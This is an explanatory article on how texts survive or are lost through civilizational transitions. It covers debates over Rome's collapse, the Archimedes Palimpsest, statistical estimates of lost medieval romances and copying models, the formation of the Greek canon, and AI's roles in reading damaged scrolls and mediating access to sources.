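# Which knowledge survives civilizational transitions, and how AI could narrow or protect the record

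## What does it mean for knowledge to survive a civilizational transition?

Knowledge survives the end of a society, or a great change in one, when people can still find it, understand it and use it afterward. Most knowledge does not survive. Most Greek and Latin literature has vanished, and so have many crafts that their practitioners never wrote down. Generations of copyists and teachers passed down what remains, with a good deal of luck. AI is now part of the subject because it helps people read burnt and erased texts, answers questions that people used to take to books, and writes a growing share of what future readers will inherit.

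A transition here means a period in which the institutions, language, religion or medium that carried knowledge fail or give way to others. Political collapse is the familiar kind. The Western Roman Empire broke up during the fifth century AD, and its last emperor lost his throne in 476. Conquest can work more slowly. Cyrus of Persia took Mesopotamia in 539 BC, and Brown, in *Increasingly Redundant*, traces the decline of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Babylonia, from that date, after which no ruler of the country claimed to be Mesopotamian. The Macedonian conquest of Egypt in 332 BC made Greek the language of government, but *Last Writing* (Houston, Baines and Cooper 2003), a comparison of how three ancient scripts fell out of use, finds Egyptian writing still active more than four hundred years later. It also gives a small case of religious change on Cyprus, where an old local script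 survived beside the Greek alphabet, probably because of its tie to a goddess cult at Paphos, and disappeared when the cult declined.

The writing medium can also change. Between the fourth and seventh centuries AD, Mediterranean scribes moved from papyrus, a paper made of pressed stalks, to parchment, made of animal skin. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in the first part of *Rome*, a series on his blog ACOUP, that losses were bound to happen during this change. He says most works that were copied onto parchment survived and the rest were lost. The late Roman West went through nearly every kind of transition within about three hundred years, so it is hard to tell which change caused the loss of a particular book.

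### The dispute over collapse

Scholars disagree about what collapse is. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined it in 1988 as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", a political process that takes a few decades at most. Jared Diamond's 2005 definition gives much more weight to a drastic fall in population. The archaeologist Guy Middleton compares the two in *Introducing Collapse* (2017) and writes that archaeologists rarely use the demographic sense and usually mean the fairly rapid end of a state. A civilization, in the sense of a shared language, literature and set of customs, tends to change into something else. Mesopotamian states rose and fell for millennia while cuneiform remained in use, perhaps until the third century AD.

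Luke Kemp, who studies the causes of collapse, writes in *The rewards of ruin* that skeletons from across continental Europe are taller after the fall of Rome, with fewer bone lesions and less tooth decay. He argues that people were healthier because nobody took their grain any more and because they had left crowded cities where disease spread. He also distrusts the frightening population figures. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to about 30,000, but many residents moved away once the free grain stopped.

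Devereaux takes the other side, at least for the West, in the third part of his series, ACOUP's *Rome* (2022). Archaeological surveys of whole landscapes for datable remains show that the number of sites in most of the western provinces fell, often by half or more, from the late third or fourth century onward. One survey near Rome found a drop of three quarters, so the city people did not all become farmers. Shipwrecks, animal bones and traces of lead pollution in ice cores also indicate less trade, less meat and less minting of coins. Devereaux grants that sixth-century villagers built in wood and owned less pottery, which makes their villages harder to find, but he thinks the decline is too large and consistent for that to explain it away.

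The evidence on height conflicts. Devereaux first cited thigh-bone measurements that fall sharply in the fifth century. He later added a note about a larger 2019 study by Willem Jongman and two colleagues, which found instead that people were shorter under the empire and taller after it, even though the empire had given them a better diet. Jongman's team blamed disease in a densely populated, well-connected world. Present evidence therefore favors Kemp on bodies and Devereaux on goods.

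Archaeologists have moved away from apocalyptic accounts of collapse, according to Middleton's (2024) review of the field, *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*. Sharratt (2023), reviewing work on the Americas, agrees that the evidence rules out accounts of disappearance, but warns that stressing continuity too much hides how varied the aftermaths were.

Average welfare is probably the wrong measure of whether texts survive, because a transition could be mild for most people and still be terrible for libraries. Middleton notes that many archaeologists think collapse hit elites hardest and peasants least. Elites and their institutions kept the books, and farmers who ate better once they stopped paying taxes did not start paying scribes. Even Devereaux, who thinks the case for continuity is stronger in language, religion and literature, writes on ACOUP that the resources for copying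 were at their lowest between the fifth and seventh centuries. Papyrus books needed to be copied onto parchment in that same period.

### Works, copies and skills

A work, such as the *Iliad*, is a text considered apart from any copy of it. A copy is one physical or digital object that carries a work. Works regularly outlive their copies. Archimedes, who died in 212 BC, wrote on papyrus, and his own papyrus perished. As the Exploratorium explains, other papyrus copies lasted long enough for scribes to keep copying the text, until one put it on parchment more than a thousand years later. A skill differs from both works and copies because it resides in people and may never have been written down.

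Knowledge sometimes passes through a bottleneck, a stage when only a few copies or practitioners carry it forward and everything later descends from them. Whatever they don't carry is lost, however common it was before.

For knowledge to stay in use through a transition, four things have to persist:

1. a carrier, which may be a book, a disk or a person;
2. someone able to read it;
3. someone with a reason to copy or teach it;
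4. the means to use it, including the tools, materials and training that a text takes for granted.

In the damp of much of Europe, a papyrus book might last only a few decades, so a text's physical survival depended on somebody wanting a new copy. Texts could be lost without anyone burning them. When people ask Devereaux about the Library of Alexandria, he answers that it declined slowly and that neglect is enough to break a chain of copying.

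A society can lose all its readers, just as it can lose all its books. By Houston and colleagues' dates, the region of the Indus civilization went without writing for more than 1,650 years after its script fell out of use around 1900 BC. They remark that a script needs only one reader in theory, but in practice it needs a society willing to keep training people to use it. According to Baines in *The Disappearance of Writing Systems*, most writing systems have probably fallen out of use, and scholars have deciphered some of them only in the last couple of centuries.

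Decipherment also shows that the carrier matters more than the other conditions. Readers, motives and tools can all disappear for centuries and return as long as the carrier survives, but a work is lost for good once its last copy has rotted.

### The Archimedes Palimpsest

A palimpsest is a manuscript whose parchment a later scribe scraped and wrote on again. The Archimedes Palimpsest looks like a Greek prayer book of 174 leaves, but seven treatises by Archimedes lie under the prayers, at right angles to them. The *Stomachion* and *The Method of Mechanical Theorems* survive nowhere else in any language, according to The Archimedes Palimpsest, the website of the project that studied the book. In the *Method*, Archimedes explains how he found results by balancing imaginary slices of one figure against another. A third treatise, *On Floating Bodies*, survives nowhere else in Greek.

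A scribe made that book in the second half of the tenth century, almost certainly in Constantinople. The city then had everything the work needed: parchment, readers, a reason to copy, and some people who could follow the proofs. About a century earlier, the scholar Leo the Geometer had directed a school in the imperial palace, where a colleague taught geometry. The Archimedes Palimpsest's *The History of the Archimedes Manuscript* credits Leo's influence for the copying of Archimedes in this period.

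Crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204. By April 1229, a manuscript of Archimedes was in pieces, probably in Jerusalem, where someone wanted a prayer book and parchment may have been scarce. The makers took apart seven old volumes, scraped the leaves, split each double sheet down the middle, turned the halves ninety degrees and folded them into a book half the size. The parchment survived, but nobody there had a reason to copy Archimedes, and perhaps nobody could have understood him.

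Writing prayers over the geometry damaged the text, but it may also have helped the text survive. Monks had a use for the prayers, so they looked after the parchment for nearly seven centuries. They might well not have done the same for a volume of geometry that no one could understand.

People who read Greek well handled the book in that time without knowing what it was. The biblical scholar Constantine Tischendorf noticed some mathematics under the prayers in the early 1840s, and one leaf later turned up in his estate. In 1899 a cataloguer, Papadopoulos-Kerameus, transcribed a few lines of the erased text. Nobody recognised the author until those lines reached Johan Ludvig Heiberg, the leading authority on Archimedes. Heiberg went to see the manuscript in 1906, had it photographed, and used what he found in a new edition of Archimedes. Being "someone able to read it" therefore took much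 more than literacy. By then mathematicians had been able to solve the kinds of problems in the *Method* with calculus for more than two hundred years, so they valued the recovered treatise as history and no longer needed it as a tool.

The worst damage to the Archimedes Palimpsest came after Heiberg studied it. The book left Constantinople in unknown circumstances, mould destroyed whole areas of text, and three leaves of Archimedes went missing. Someone painted portraits of the four Evangelists over other pages, copying them from a 1929 publication. An anonymous collector bought what was left for $2 million in 1998 and deposited it at the Walters Art Museum in Baltimore.

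Reading the erased text again took several attempts. The imaging scientist Roger Easton and his colleagues photographed pages at many wavelengths and processed the images so that the prayers faded into the parchment. The results looked spectacular, but the scholars could hardly use them. Easton's *Multi-Spectral Imaging of the Archimedes Palimpsest* reports that they found the images blurred, noisy and too low in resolution. Removing the prayers had also been a mistake, because it revealed nothing underneath them and confused the reader.

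A simpler method worked. In red light, the Archimedes ink almost disappears while the prayer ink stays dark. Under ultraviolet light, the parchment glows and the older Archimedes text stands out against it. When the team combined the two pictures, the parchment came out white, the prayers black and the Archimedes text red, according to VPM (2006), a public broadcaster in Virginia. For the hardest passages, the team used X-ray fluorescence, which detects the chemical elements in ink, even through a layer of paint.

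One of the three missing leaves has since reappeared. Victor Gysembergh, a researcher at the French national research centre, found it in a museum in Blois and matched it to Heiberg's photographs, according to CNRS's *Lost page of the Archimedes Palimpsest identified in Blois, central France* (2026). One side is still largely legible, but the other is covered by a picture of the prophet Daniel, which an owner apparently added around 1942 to raise the price. Gysembergh is now working with AI specialists on software to pick out erased writing faster. Sorbonne Université's *A page of the Archimedes Palimpsest rediscovered after more than a century* (2026) puts the number of palimpsests in the hundreds of thousands, most of them barely explored.

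### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging what once existed from what happens to remain. Kemp thinks it has distorted the whole history of collapse. The people who could write worked for kings, merchants and priests, so the surviving laments give what he calls the "1 per cent view", while the nine in ten Romans who lived in the countryside left far fewer traces. Climate also affects what survives. Ancient papyri last almost exclusively in deserts, so historians can read a bill of sale for an Egyptian donkey but have very little of the kind from Gaul.

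How people treated their dead also affects which skeletons survive, and this matters for the argument about height. Rich Romans tended to cremate their dead, while the peoples before them and the Christians after them buried rich and poor alike. Skeletons from the Roman period may therefore come disproportionately from the poor. Jongman's team considered this possibility and dismissed it, but Devereaux, on ACOUP, is not convinced. If he is right, some of the apparent increase in height after Rome's fall reflects a change in funeral customs.

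Lost works leave traces in other people's writing. Old catalogues list books that nobody can now find, and authors quote or summarise one another. Isidore of Seville's encyclopedia, from the early seventh century, preserves scraps of many classical texts that are otherwise lost. Fragments also turn up on papyrus. Scholars knew the Athenian orator Hyperides only from papyrus fragments and quotations until the palimpsest yielded ten leaves of his speeches.

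All these traces favour works that somebody once thought worth listing, quoting or copying, so a count of lost works based on known titles is a minimum. The palimpsest also contains fourteen leaves of a commentary on Aristotle's *Categories* that appears in no other source. Nobody knew the commentary had existed until those leaves were found, so it could not have been counted as lost.

### Where AI comes in

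AI has three roles in this history. One is reading damaged records. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum. Unrolling the scrolls would severely damage them, so researchers scan them and unwrap them by computer. In 2023, an AI system picked out the first word inside one of the closed scrolls. Clubic's *Après ses premiers succès sur les papyrus d'Herculanum, cette IA poursuit l’exploration* (2026) reports that the teams of the Vesuvius Challenge, the project behind that work, have since read one entire scroll and dozens of columns from two more, and that they have 11.5 million euros of European funding to continue.

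AI is also an intermediary between people and sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about Archimedes gets a selective summary and may never open his treatises. Isidore's readers were in a similar position, and for some of the books he drew on, only his summary survives.

AI's remaining role is to store knowledge. The numbers a language model learns during training hold a compressed, imperfect version of much of the text it has processed. A file of those numbers is a kind of carrier, but people can't read it directly, and it is useless without working computers.

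The claim that the spread of AI amounts to a transition still needs to be tested. A better way of searching libraries would not qualify, because the definition requires something that carried knowledge to fail or give way. That would happen if people stopped going to the sources, and publishers, archives and teachers then lost their reason to maintain them.

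## How much of what was written has been lost?

To compare the spread of AI with earlier transitions, we need some idea of how much knowledge those transitions destroyed. The best figures come from medieval Europe, where enough books and book lists remain for researchers to estimate what is missing. The share lost depends on whether one counts works or copies. Roughly half of the medieval French romances about knights survive in at least one copy, but at most about one in twenty of all the copies survives. Nobody has a reliable percentage for Greek and Roman literature, whether of works or of copies.

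### Old catalogues

The simplest way to estimate the loss is to take a medieval library's list of its books and see how many survive today. St Donatian's in Bruges listed 109 books around 1265, and one survives. The abbey of Egmond, in Holland, listed 232 around 1400, and 14 survive. The historian Declercq cites both lists in *Comment on "How Science Survived"* and points out how much a book's survival depended on the library that held it. Scholars can still trace more than 6,000 medieval books to some 500 libraries in Great Britain, but nearly half come from only 14 libraries.

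Studies of library catalogues from the Holy Roman Empire estimate that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and about 20% of expensive ones survive, according to *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022). Both figures are probably too high for stories that people read for pleasure, because church institutions drew up most of the catalogues, the catalogues often left out cheap books, and a collection with a catalogue had somebody looking after it. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025), a preprint, collects some figures from outside the church. The French royal library at the Louvre lost 92% of its books, and the few aristocratic libraries with usable records lost all of theirs.

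Early printed books allow a better check, because historians sometimes know how many copies a printer made. Among books printed in Venice in the fifteenth century, 73% of the copies of a church law collection printed on parchment have disappeared, compared with 99.3% of the copies of popular tales of chivalry.

All these figures measure the loss of copies, and losing 93% of copies could mean losing most works or hardly any. We can't tell which from catalogues, because many works were never listed in one.

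### Estimating the works nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem, because a survey of a forest always misses some rare species and they want to know how many. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for estimating that number, now called Chao1. She later joined Kestemont's team to apply it to medieval heroic and chivalric stories in six languages. The team treated each work as a species and each surviving copy as a sighting.

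The formula relies on the rarest works. A romance that survives in one copy was nearly lost, so a literature with many such romances has probably lost many others. If most works survive in several copies, few are likely to be missing. Alan Turing established during his wartime codebreaking that the counts of items seen once and twice contain most of the information about unseen items.

Let *S* be the number of surviving works, *f*₁ the number that survive in exactly one copy, and *f*₂ the number that survive in exactly two. Then:

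original works ≥ *S* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

(The full version multiplies the last term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of surviving copies. With hundreds of copies this makes almost no difference.)

In French, 222 works survive, 90 of them in one copy and 21 in two. The formula gives a minimum of 90² / (2 × 21), or about 193, missing works, so there were originally at least 415. The survival rate is therefore at most 222 / 415, or 53.5%.

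An extension of the method estimates the lost copies. Chao1 finds no missing works once every known work has at least two copies, so the team calculated how many more copies would have to turn up before that happened. If *x* is the number of extra copies as a multiple of those that survive, it satisfies:

2 × *f*₁ × (1 + *x*) = e^(2 × *f*₂ × *x* / *f*₁)

For French, *x* is about 17.4. The 1,473 surviving copies are then what is left of roughly 27,000, or 5.4%.

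The table gives the results that Kestemont and colleagues obtained for all six languages, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Language | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Works surviving | Copies surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% (34–67) | 7.5% (4.0–14.0) |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% (23–57) | 4.9% (2.4–8.7) |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% (43–64) | 5.4% (3.8–7.4) |
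| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% (65–92) | 14.5% (8.6–25.5) |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% (63–91) | 16.9% (10.2–28.6) |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% (70–91) | 19.2% (11.9–31.0) |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% (63–74) | 9.0% (7.5–10.7) |

The 9% survival rate for copies is close to the 7% that historians had worked out from catalogues, which is encouraging because the two methods use different evidence. The 68% for works is probably too high. It comes from pooling the six languages before applying the formula, which never gives a higher total than applying it to each language and adding the results. Adding the six separate minimums gives about 1,290 original works instead of 1,170, and a survival rate of 62%.

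The wide intervals are justified. The English estimate depends on just eight works that survive in two copies. If there had been twelve, with everything else the same, it would have risen from 39% to nearly half. The estimates also depend on the formula. One that book historians developed for printed editions gives 37% for French instead of 53.5%. But all the formulas the team tried rank Dutch, English and French below the other three.

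Language is also an awkward way to divide a literature. Many people in medieval England read and wrote romances in Anglo-Norman, the French of the Norman conquerors. When the team added those romances to the English ones, survival rose to 51.6%.

The estimate of lost works includes some that still exist, because the team counted only medieval copies. Eight older Irish tales, including *Buile Shuibhne*, the story of a king who goes mad in battle, survive only in copies made after 1600, so the formula in effect treats them as missing.

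Unidentified fragments can make Chao1's estimate of the original number of works too high. Bookbinders cut up old parchment to stiffen spines, and a strip with a few lines of verse can be very hard to identify. If nobody recognises that it belongs to a known romance, it enters the data as a new work surviving in a single copy. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Saved in translation?* that this inflates the number of single-copy works, which the formula squares. If nine of the 90 French works in one copy were pieces of well-attested romances, the estimated original total would fall from 415 to about 369. The estimate is therefore a firm minimum only if scholars have sorted the fragments correctly.

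In the same 2026 study, Kestemont and colleagues estimate that French and Dutch once shared at least 57 stories, with an interval from 45 to 165. Scholars can identify 38 today. Most of the others survive in French but have lost their Dutch translations. A leather shoe cover from fourteenth-century Mechelen shows a scene from the story of Tristan with a Dutch quotation that probably comes from a lost translation. The team found much less evidence of stories that disappeared from both languages. Translation gave a story a second set of copies, so the story often survived when its text in one language was lost.

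### Evenness

Two literatures can lose the same share of their copies but very different shares of their works, depending on their evenness, or how equally the copies are spread across the works.

Suppose two literatures each have ten works and a hundred copies in total. In the first, every work has ten copies. In the second, one popular work has 91 copies and the other nine have one each. If 90% of the copies in each literature are destroyed at random, each work in the first has a 65% chance of keeping at least one copy, so six or seven works survive on average. In the second, the popular work is almost certain to survive and the others have a 10% chance each, so fewer than two works survive on average.

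Kestemont and colleagues measure evenness on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate an effective number of works, *D*, which gives rare works less weight, and take (*D* − 1) / (*S* − 1), where *S* here is the estimated original number of works. By one common calculation of *D*, the uneven literature above has only 1.2 effective works and an evenness of about 0.02. The even literature has an evenness of 1.

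Copies of medieval French works are spread very unevenly, with a few very popular romances and many works in only one or two copies. Icelandic and Irish copies are spread much more evenly. The team thinks this helped the two island literatures keep more of their works, and compares them to island ecosystems, where species also tend to be more equal in number. The team also simulated people copying stories from their neighbours with no preference for any story. The fewer neighbours each person had, the more even the results were, which would fit small and scattered communities.

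The arithmetic of evenness is sound, but the island explanation is less certain. English was also an island literature and had the lowest survival rate of all, while German, which wasn't an island literature, survived about as well as Icelandic. The researchers didn't compare their simulations with the actual literatures, because nobody knows how many people in medieval Europe could read. They also calculated evenness from the same surviving copies they used to estimate survival rates, so the link between the two isn't independent evidence.

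### A model of copying and loss

Chao1 does not account for time. A book from 1150 had three more centuries in which it could be destroyed than a book from 1450, and the later book had to be copied from an earlier one. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau address this in their 2025 preprint with a birth-death model, which biologists use to study populations.

In the model, each work starts as one copy, the author's own. In each short time step, every existing copy has a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being destroyed. These chances are the same for every work, so whether a work spreads or disappears depends only on luck, a process called pure drift.

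The simulation covers 500 years. For the first 250, roughly from the rise of French fiction to the arrival of printing, scribes copy books while older ones are lost. For the next 250, copying has stopped and books continue to be lost, until modern libraries begin to protect what remains. Each step lasts three months, about the time a professional scribe needed to copy a 200-leaf book.

Camps and colleagues searched for the rates that best reproduced the surviving French romances. In the middle of the range they settled on, the copying rate λ is 0.0085 per step and the loss rate μ is 0.0038. The chance that a work has died out after *t* steps of the copying period is:

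μ(*N* − 1) / (λ*N* − μ), where *N* = e^((λ − μ)*t*)

*N* is the average number of copies per work at that time, counting extinct works as zero.

At these rates, a work that exists in a single copy has a 31% chance of being lost before anyone makes another. After 50 years, 33 of every 100 works have been lost, and after 250 years just under 45 have, so about three quarters of those losses happen in the first 50 years. A new work with one or two copies is in constant danger, much as rare content tends to disappear first when AI models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Works that survive this early period usually have many copies.

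Once copying stops, each copy has a 2.2% chance of lasting another 250 years. Works with few copies now disappear too, which removes another 10 of the original 100 works and leaves just over 45. A far smaller share of the copies survives. Each work had an average of 198 over the whole copying period, including the original, and about 2.5 of them, or 1.2%, remain at the end.

In this simulation, more than half of the works disappear through ordinary wear and neglect, without any library fires or invasions. This gives some support to Kestemont (2026), whose essay on the destruction of books, *Hoe taai zijn boeken?*, argues that popular accounts of famous disasters, from Alexandria to the bombing of London, are often inaccurate and sometimes exaggerate the damage.

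### Why the published figure changed

The preprint on the model put the loss of copies at 99%, but Popular Science's *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time* reported in July 2026 that over 95% had disappeared. The journal article, *On the transmission of texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2026), also gives "more than 95%". It covers two extra scenarios, in which more copies survive.

In one of these, a work's popularity fades, so scribes copy it at twice the average rate when it is new and the rate then falls steadily to zero. The other keeps the copying rate constant but destroys half of all copies at once, midway through the copying period, to imitate a disaster such as the Black Death.

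| | Works surviving | Copies surviving | Family trees that split in two at the root | Imbalance of the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 42% | 1.4% | 65% | 0.83 |
| Fading popularity | 66% | 4.4% | 57% | 0.76 |
| Sudden disaster | 48% | 3.3% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Real French romances | unknown | unknown | 77% | 0.93 |

With constant rates, the loss of copies is still 98.6%, so the preprint and the article agree where they test the same thing. The headline figure of 60% of works lost is the top of a range that starts at 34%.

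More works survive in the model when their popularity fades, because the early burst of copying quickly gives a new work enough copies that one accident cannot wipe it out. Camps and colleagues point out that some medieval authors, including Hildegard von Bingen and Christine de Pizan, organised the copying of their own works, which, judging by the model, was a good strategy.

Works that survive have also lost some of their early copies. In most of the simulations, the latest common ancestor of all the surviving copies is about two rounds of copying away from the author's original. All the copies outside that ancestor's branch are lost, along with any wording that only they preserved. Editors who compare the surviving copies can work back to that ancestor but usually no further.

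The low survival rate for copies partly reflects the model's assumptions. The team considered only loss rates that earlier evidence made plausible, which meant that between 0.1% and 10% of copies would survive 500 years. The estimate for works is more informative because hardly anyone had a figure for those beforehand.

The researchers also tested Chao1 on their simulated literatures, whose true survival rates they knew. The formula estimated that between 87% and 90% of works survived, but the real rates were 42% to 66%. Many of the simulated works had almost no chance of surviving, and such works don't show up in the counts of rare works that the formula uses. The researchers think the error would be smaller for real literature, where copies are distributed differently. Even so, a "maximum" survival rate can be far above the real one.

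### Where chance falls short

The last two columns of the table concern an old dispute about stemmas, the family trees that scholars draw of a work's copies. Scribes repeat one another's mistakes, so scholars can use shared mistakes to draw these trees. In 1928 the French philologist Joseph Bédier noticed that nearly all stemmas split into exactly two branches at the root, and he blamed the scholars who drew them. The model doesn't include scholars' bias, yet most of its trees also split in two, so copying and loss alone can produce much of Bédier's pattern.

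The fit isn't perfect, because real trees are more lopsided than simulated ones. The imbalance score in the table is the share of groups of three copies in which two are more closely related to each other than to the third. The real value is 0.93, and no scenario comes close to it.

The dates of surviving copies are a bigger problem for the basic model. In the model, the number of surviving copies, counted by when they were made, rises exponentially toward the end of the copying period because there are ever more books to copy from. The actual number rises and falls, reflecting literary fashion, the Black Death of 1346–1353 and the Hundred Years' War.

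The simulated literatures also contain too few works that survive in many copies. In the model, the number of works falls exponentially as the number of surviving copies rises, so works with dozens of copies should be extremely rare, but they are much more common in the real corpus. Camps and colleagues conclude that drift can't be the whole explanation. Outside events also played a part, they argue, and perhaps so did selection, meaning that a work's qualities, or the people who wanted it, affected its chances of survival.

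This mismatch doesn't prove that the better or more useful works survived. The researchers suggest that many of the great successes could come from authors making new works out of old ones, which their model leaves out. Kestemont's simulations also produced very uneven literatures when people copied without any preference. The mismatch is strong evidence against a model in which every copy of every work always has the same prospects, but it doesn't show why the prospects differed.

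*Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?* (Godreau, Moins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, has started to address this. It lets the rates of copying and loss change over time and distinguishes books meant for a library shelf from books meant for heavy use. Its preliminary results match the known ups and downs of medieval history and help to explain why some very old copies outlasted the later copies descended from them.

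### The dispute over Bede

Twenty years earlier, Cisne (2005) had used a similar approach in *How Science Survived* and reached a much more optimistic answer. He borrowed an equation that biologists use for a population that grows until it fills its environment. For a book, the limit is the number of libraries and readers who want a copy. Cisne fitted the resulting S-shaped curve to the surviving copies of four scientific texts by Bede, an eighth-century English monk. He concluded that a popular medieval text had less than a 7% chance of dying out between its creation and today, as Science News' *Manuscripts as Fossils* reported. For Bede's textbook on the calendar, his figures implied that just under 300 ninth-century copies were made and that two in every seven still exist.

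Declercq replied that 300 was far too few. Charlemagne had put the calendar on the school curriculum in 789, and his empire had 180 cathedrals and 700 monasteries, each with a library. Including England and Ireland, there could have been at least 1,000 copies, and many libraries owned more than one. About 85 copies survive, which is two sevenths of 300. If there were 1,000 copies, the survival rate would be 8.5%, much closer to the rates from catalogues and from Chao1.

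He also explained why the curve had misled Cisne. Few copies of anything survive from before the ninth century, partly because scribes then adopted a new script and the older books became hard to read. Scholars know of about 500 manuscripts from the 250 years before 750, and about 7,000 from the 150 years after. By the twelfth century, many of the old textbooks were out of date and fewer people copied them. Almost any text from Bede's time will therefore show a steep rise and then a levelling off, whatever share of its copies has been lost.

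Declercq's objection to constant rates also applies to the simplest version of the newer model, which is a good reason to prefer the range from its three scenarios to any single figure. A further weakness of Cisne's sample is that all four texts survive and Bede was one of the most successful authors of the early Middle Ages. These texts can show how a successful work spread, but they are a poor guide to an ordinary work's chances of survival.

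### Does 1% of ancient literature survive?

None of these methods transfers easily to Greece and Rome. Most surviving ancient works exist only in medieval copies, made after other works had already been lost in the move from papyrus to parchment. The number of copies of a Latin poem mainly reflects how much medieval scribes wanted it, and is weak evidence of how many Romans owned one. Applying Chao1 to those copies would at best estimate how many ancient works were still available in the Middle Ages. Camps's team now wants to study ancient Greek plays, according to Popular Science, and has already tried to study the writings of the Church Fathers.

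Nobody has a complete list of what the ancients wrote, so the often-repeated claim that only 1% of ancient literature survives should not be treated as a measurement. It is also unclear whether the 1% refers to copies, works or authors. In the worked example for French romances, about 1% of copies survive but 45% of works do. Counting authors would also be a poor measure, because one author might have written a single short poem and another a hundred books, and somebody would have to decide how much quotation in another writer's book counts as survival. The true share of ancient works that survive could be well above or well below 1%.

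## Why did some texts outlast others?

Luck explains much of the loss, but the simulations of medieval copying produced too few works with dozens of copies, so something else must have kept certain texts in demand. For Greek and Latin literature, the best explanation is teaching. Schools needed new copies of the same few works century after century, and most of what they left out disappeared. Other texts survived because people translated them, or because a religion required its followers to repeat them word for word. Book burnings and library fires caused less of the loss than people often assume, but they could be decisive when few copies existed or most were in one building.

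### Early popularity

Medieval copies are weak evidence of what ancient people read, but archaeological finds, mostly from Egypt, provide a separate sample. *From Posidippus to Palladas* (Van Minnen, 2013) puts the number of ancient literary items at about 11,600, including more than 8,600 papyri. Many are single sheets, and nearly all date from between 400 BC and AD 900.

Netz (2020), in *Scale, Space, and Canon in Ancient Literary Culture*, used the papyri to study the formation of the Greek canon, the works that schools and readers treated as worth knowing. He found that the authors and genres common on papyrus broadly match those in medieval manuscripts. The canon was already stable under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt until 30 BC, and later generations added only a few names. If he is right, medieval copyists mostly preserved a selection that readers had made more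 than a thousand years earlier.

Netz thinks antiquity probably had 30,000 to 40,000 authors, and that we have some trace of one in nine to one in five of them. The loss of the rest doesn't trouble him, because "we know of almost everyone worth knowing". This judgment treats popularity as the measure of worth, and a trace may be only a name in somebody else's book.

Elsner (2021), reviewing *Scale, space and canon in ancient literary culture*, accepts much of Netz's account but points out that the literary papyri come overwhelmingly from one Egyptian town, Oxyrhynchus. The account also stops around the time Christianity took over and books with pages replaced rolls, so it can't explain later copyists' choices.

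Kaldellis (2012), in *The Byzantine Role in the Making of the Corpus of Classical Greek Historiography*, argues that Byzantine interests largely decided which Greek historians survive. Byzantium is the modern name for the eastern Roman Empire, ruled from Constantinople. Its people considered themselves Romans and wanted histories of Rome, especially of its changes of regime. As Christians, they also wanted the background to the Bible. They had little interest in the kingdoms that followed Alexander the Great or in the histories of single cities. Josephus, who wrote about the Jews and their war with Rome, survives at length. Hieronymus of Cardia, who lived through the wars between Alexander's generals and wrote their history, survives only in what other writers took from him.

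Elsner doesn't think the two accounts necessarily conflict. Kaldellis grants that the three classical historians, Herodotus, Thucydides and Xenophon, benefited from the literary reputation that ancient readers had given them. Early popularity therefore explains why the core of the canon survived, and Byzantine taste explains why most of the other historians did.

### Menander

Menander, who wrote comedies in Athens around 300 BC, is the hardest case for Netz. Pieces of at least 66 copies of his plays survive from Egypt. Of the 40 that were rolls, 15 were on the backs of old accounts, registers and other documents. Some of these are written so hastily that readers probably made them for their own use. Yet no medieval manuscript tradition of the plays survives, and at the end of the eighteenth century scholars had only quotations from them. Even after the papyrus finds, only one of his 108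 plays, *Dyskolos* ("The Grouch"), is more or less complete, according to Interesting Literature's *Five Fascinating Facts about Menander* (2017).

A popular author is much more likely to disappear through something that affects all the copies of his work at once, such as teachers dropping him, than through separate accidents. If 50 copies remained in late antiquity, and each independently had a 90% chance of perishing before anyone recopied it, all 50 would perish only about once in 200 cases. Netz's suggestion that "perhaps Menander just had worse luck with Byzantine fires" therefore seems unlikely.

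Damen's *Classical Drama and Theatre* (2021) links Menander's decline in the schools to his language. Menander wrote in the everyday Greek of his own time. Later teachers ranked it below the fifth-century BC Greek of Euripides and left him out of the works they used to teach good Greek. The grammarian Phrynichus was already attacking his vocabulary in the second century AD. From the fourth century AD, Aristophanes, whose comedies are older and much ruder, overtook him in the schools.

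The loss of other comic writers' plays from the period also supports Damen's explanation. After Aristophanes' *Wealth*, staged in 388 BC, the next complete comedy that survives is *Dyskolos* itself, from 316 BC (Lowe 2008, *New Comedy and Menander*). So medieval copyists preserved no complete Greek comedy from after 388 BC. A preference for older Greek would explain this more easily than accidental fires, which would have had to destroy the work of dozens of authors.

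Pearse, in *Did the plays of Menander survive to the renaissance*, describes leaves from a parchment copy of Menander's comedies that were erased and reused for Christian sermons in Syriac. Half of the recovered verses come from *Dyskolos* and half from a play previously unknown to scholars. Schools did use collections of one-line maxims under Menander's name, though some were not his, and medieval scribes copied these collections.

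### The plays that schools taught

Scholars can estimate how many Greek tragedies once existed because the main festival at Athens staged nine new ones each year. Lardinois (2022), in *Creation or Confirmation of the Canon?*, puts the total for the fifth century BC at around 900. Only 32 tragedies survive, about 3.6% of that total, and all are attributed to Aeschylus, Sophocles or Euripides, although at least fifty other playwrights were active. The survival rate for all Greek tragedies must be lower, since Finglass, in *The Textual Transmission of Euripides' Dramas*, thinks the number of tragedies and satyr plays (comic companions to tragedy) written by Greek playwrights was in the low thousands.

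The narrowing of Greek tragedy to Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides had begun by 405 BC, when a character in Aristophanes complained that Athens had no good tragic poets left now that the three were dead. Over the following century, actors revived their plays more than anyone else's. Around 330 BC, the statesman Lycurgus put up bronze statues of the three and had official copies of their plays placed in the city's archives. Lardinois thinks Lycurgus did little to create their fame and was using it to restore the standing of Athens, which had just lost its independence to Macedon.

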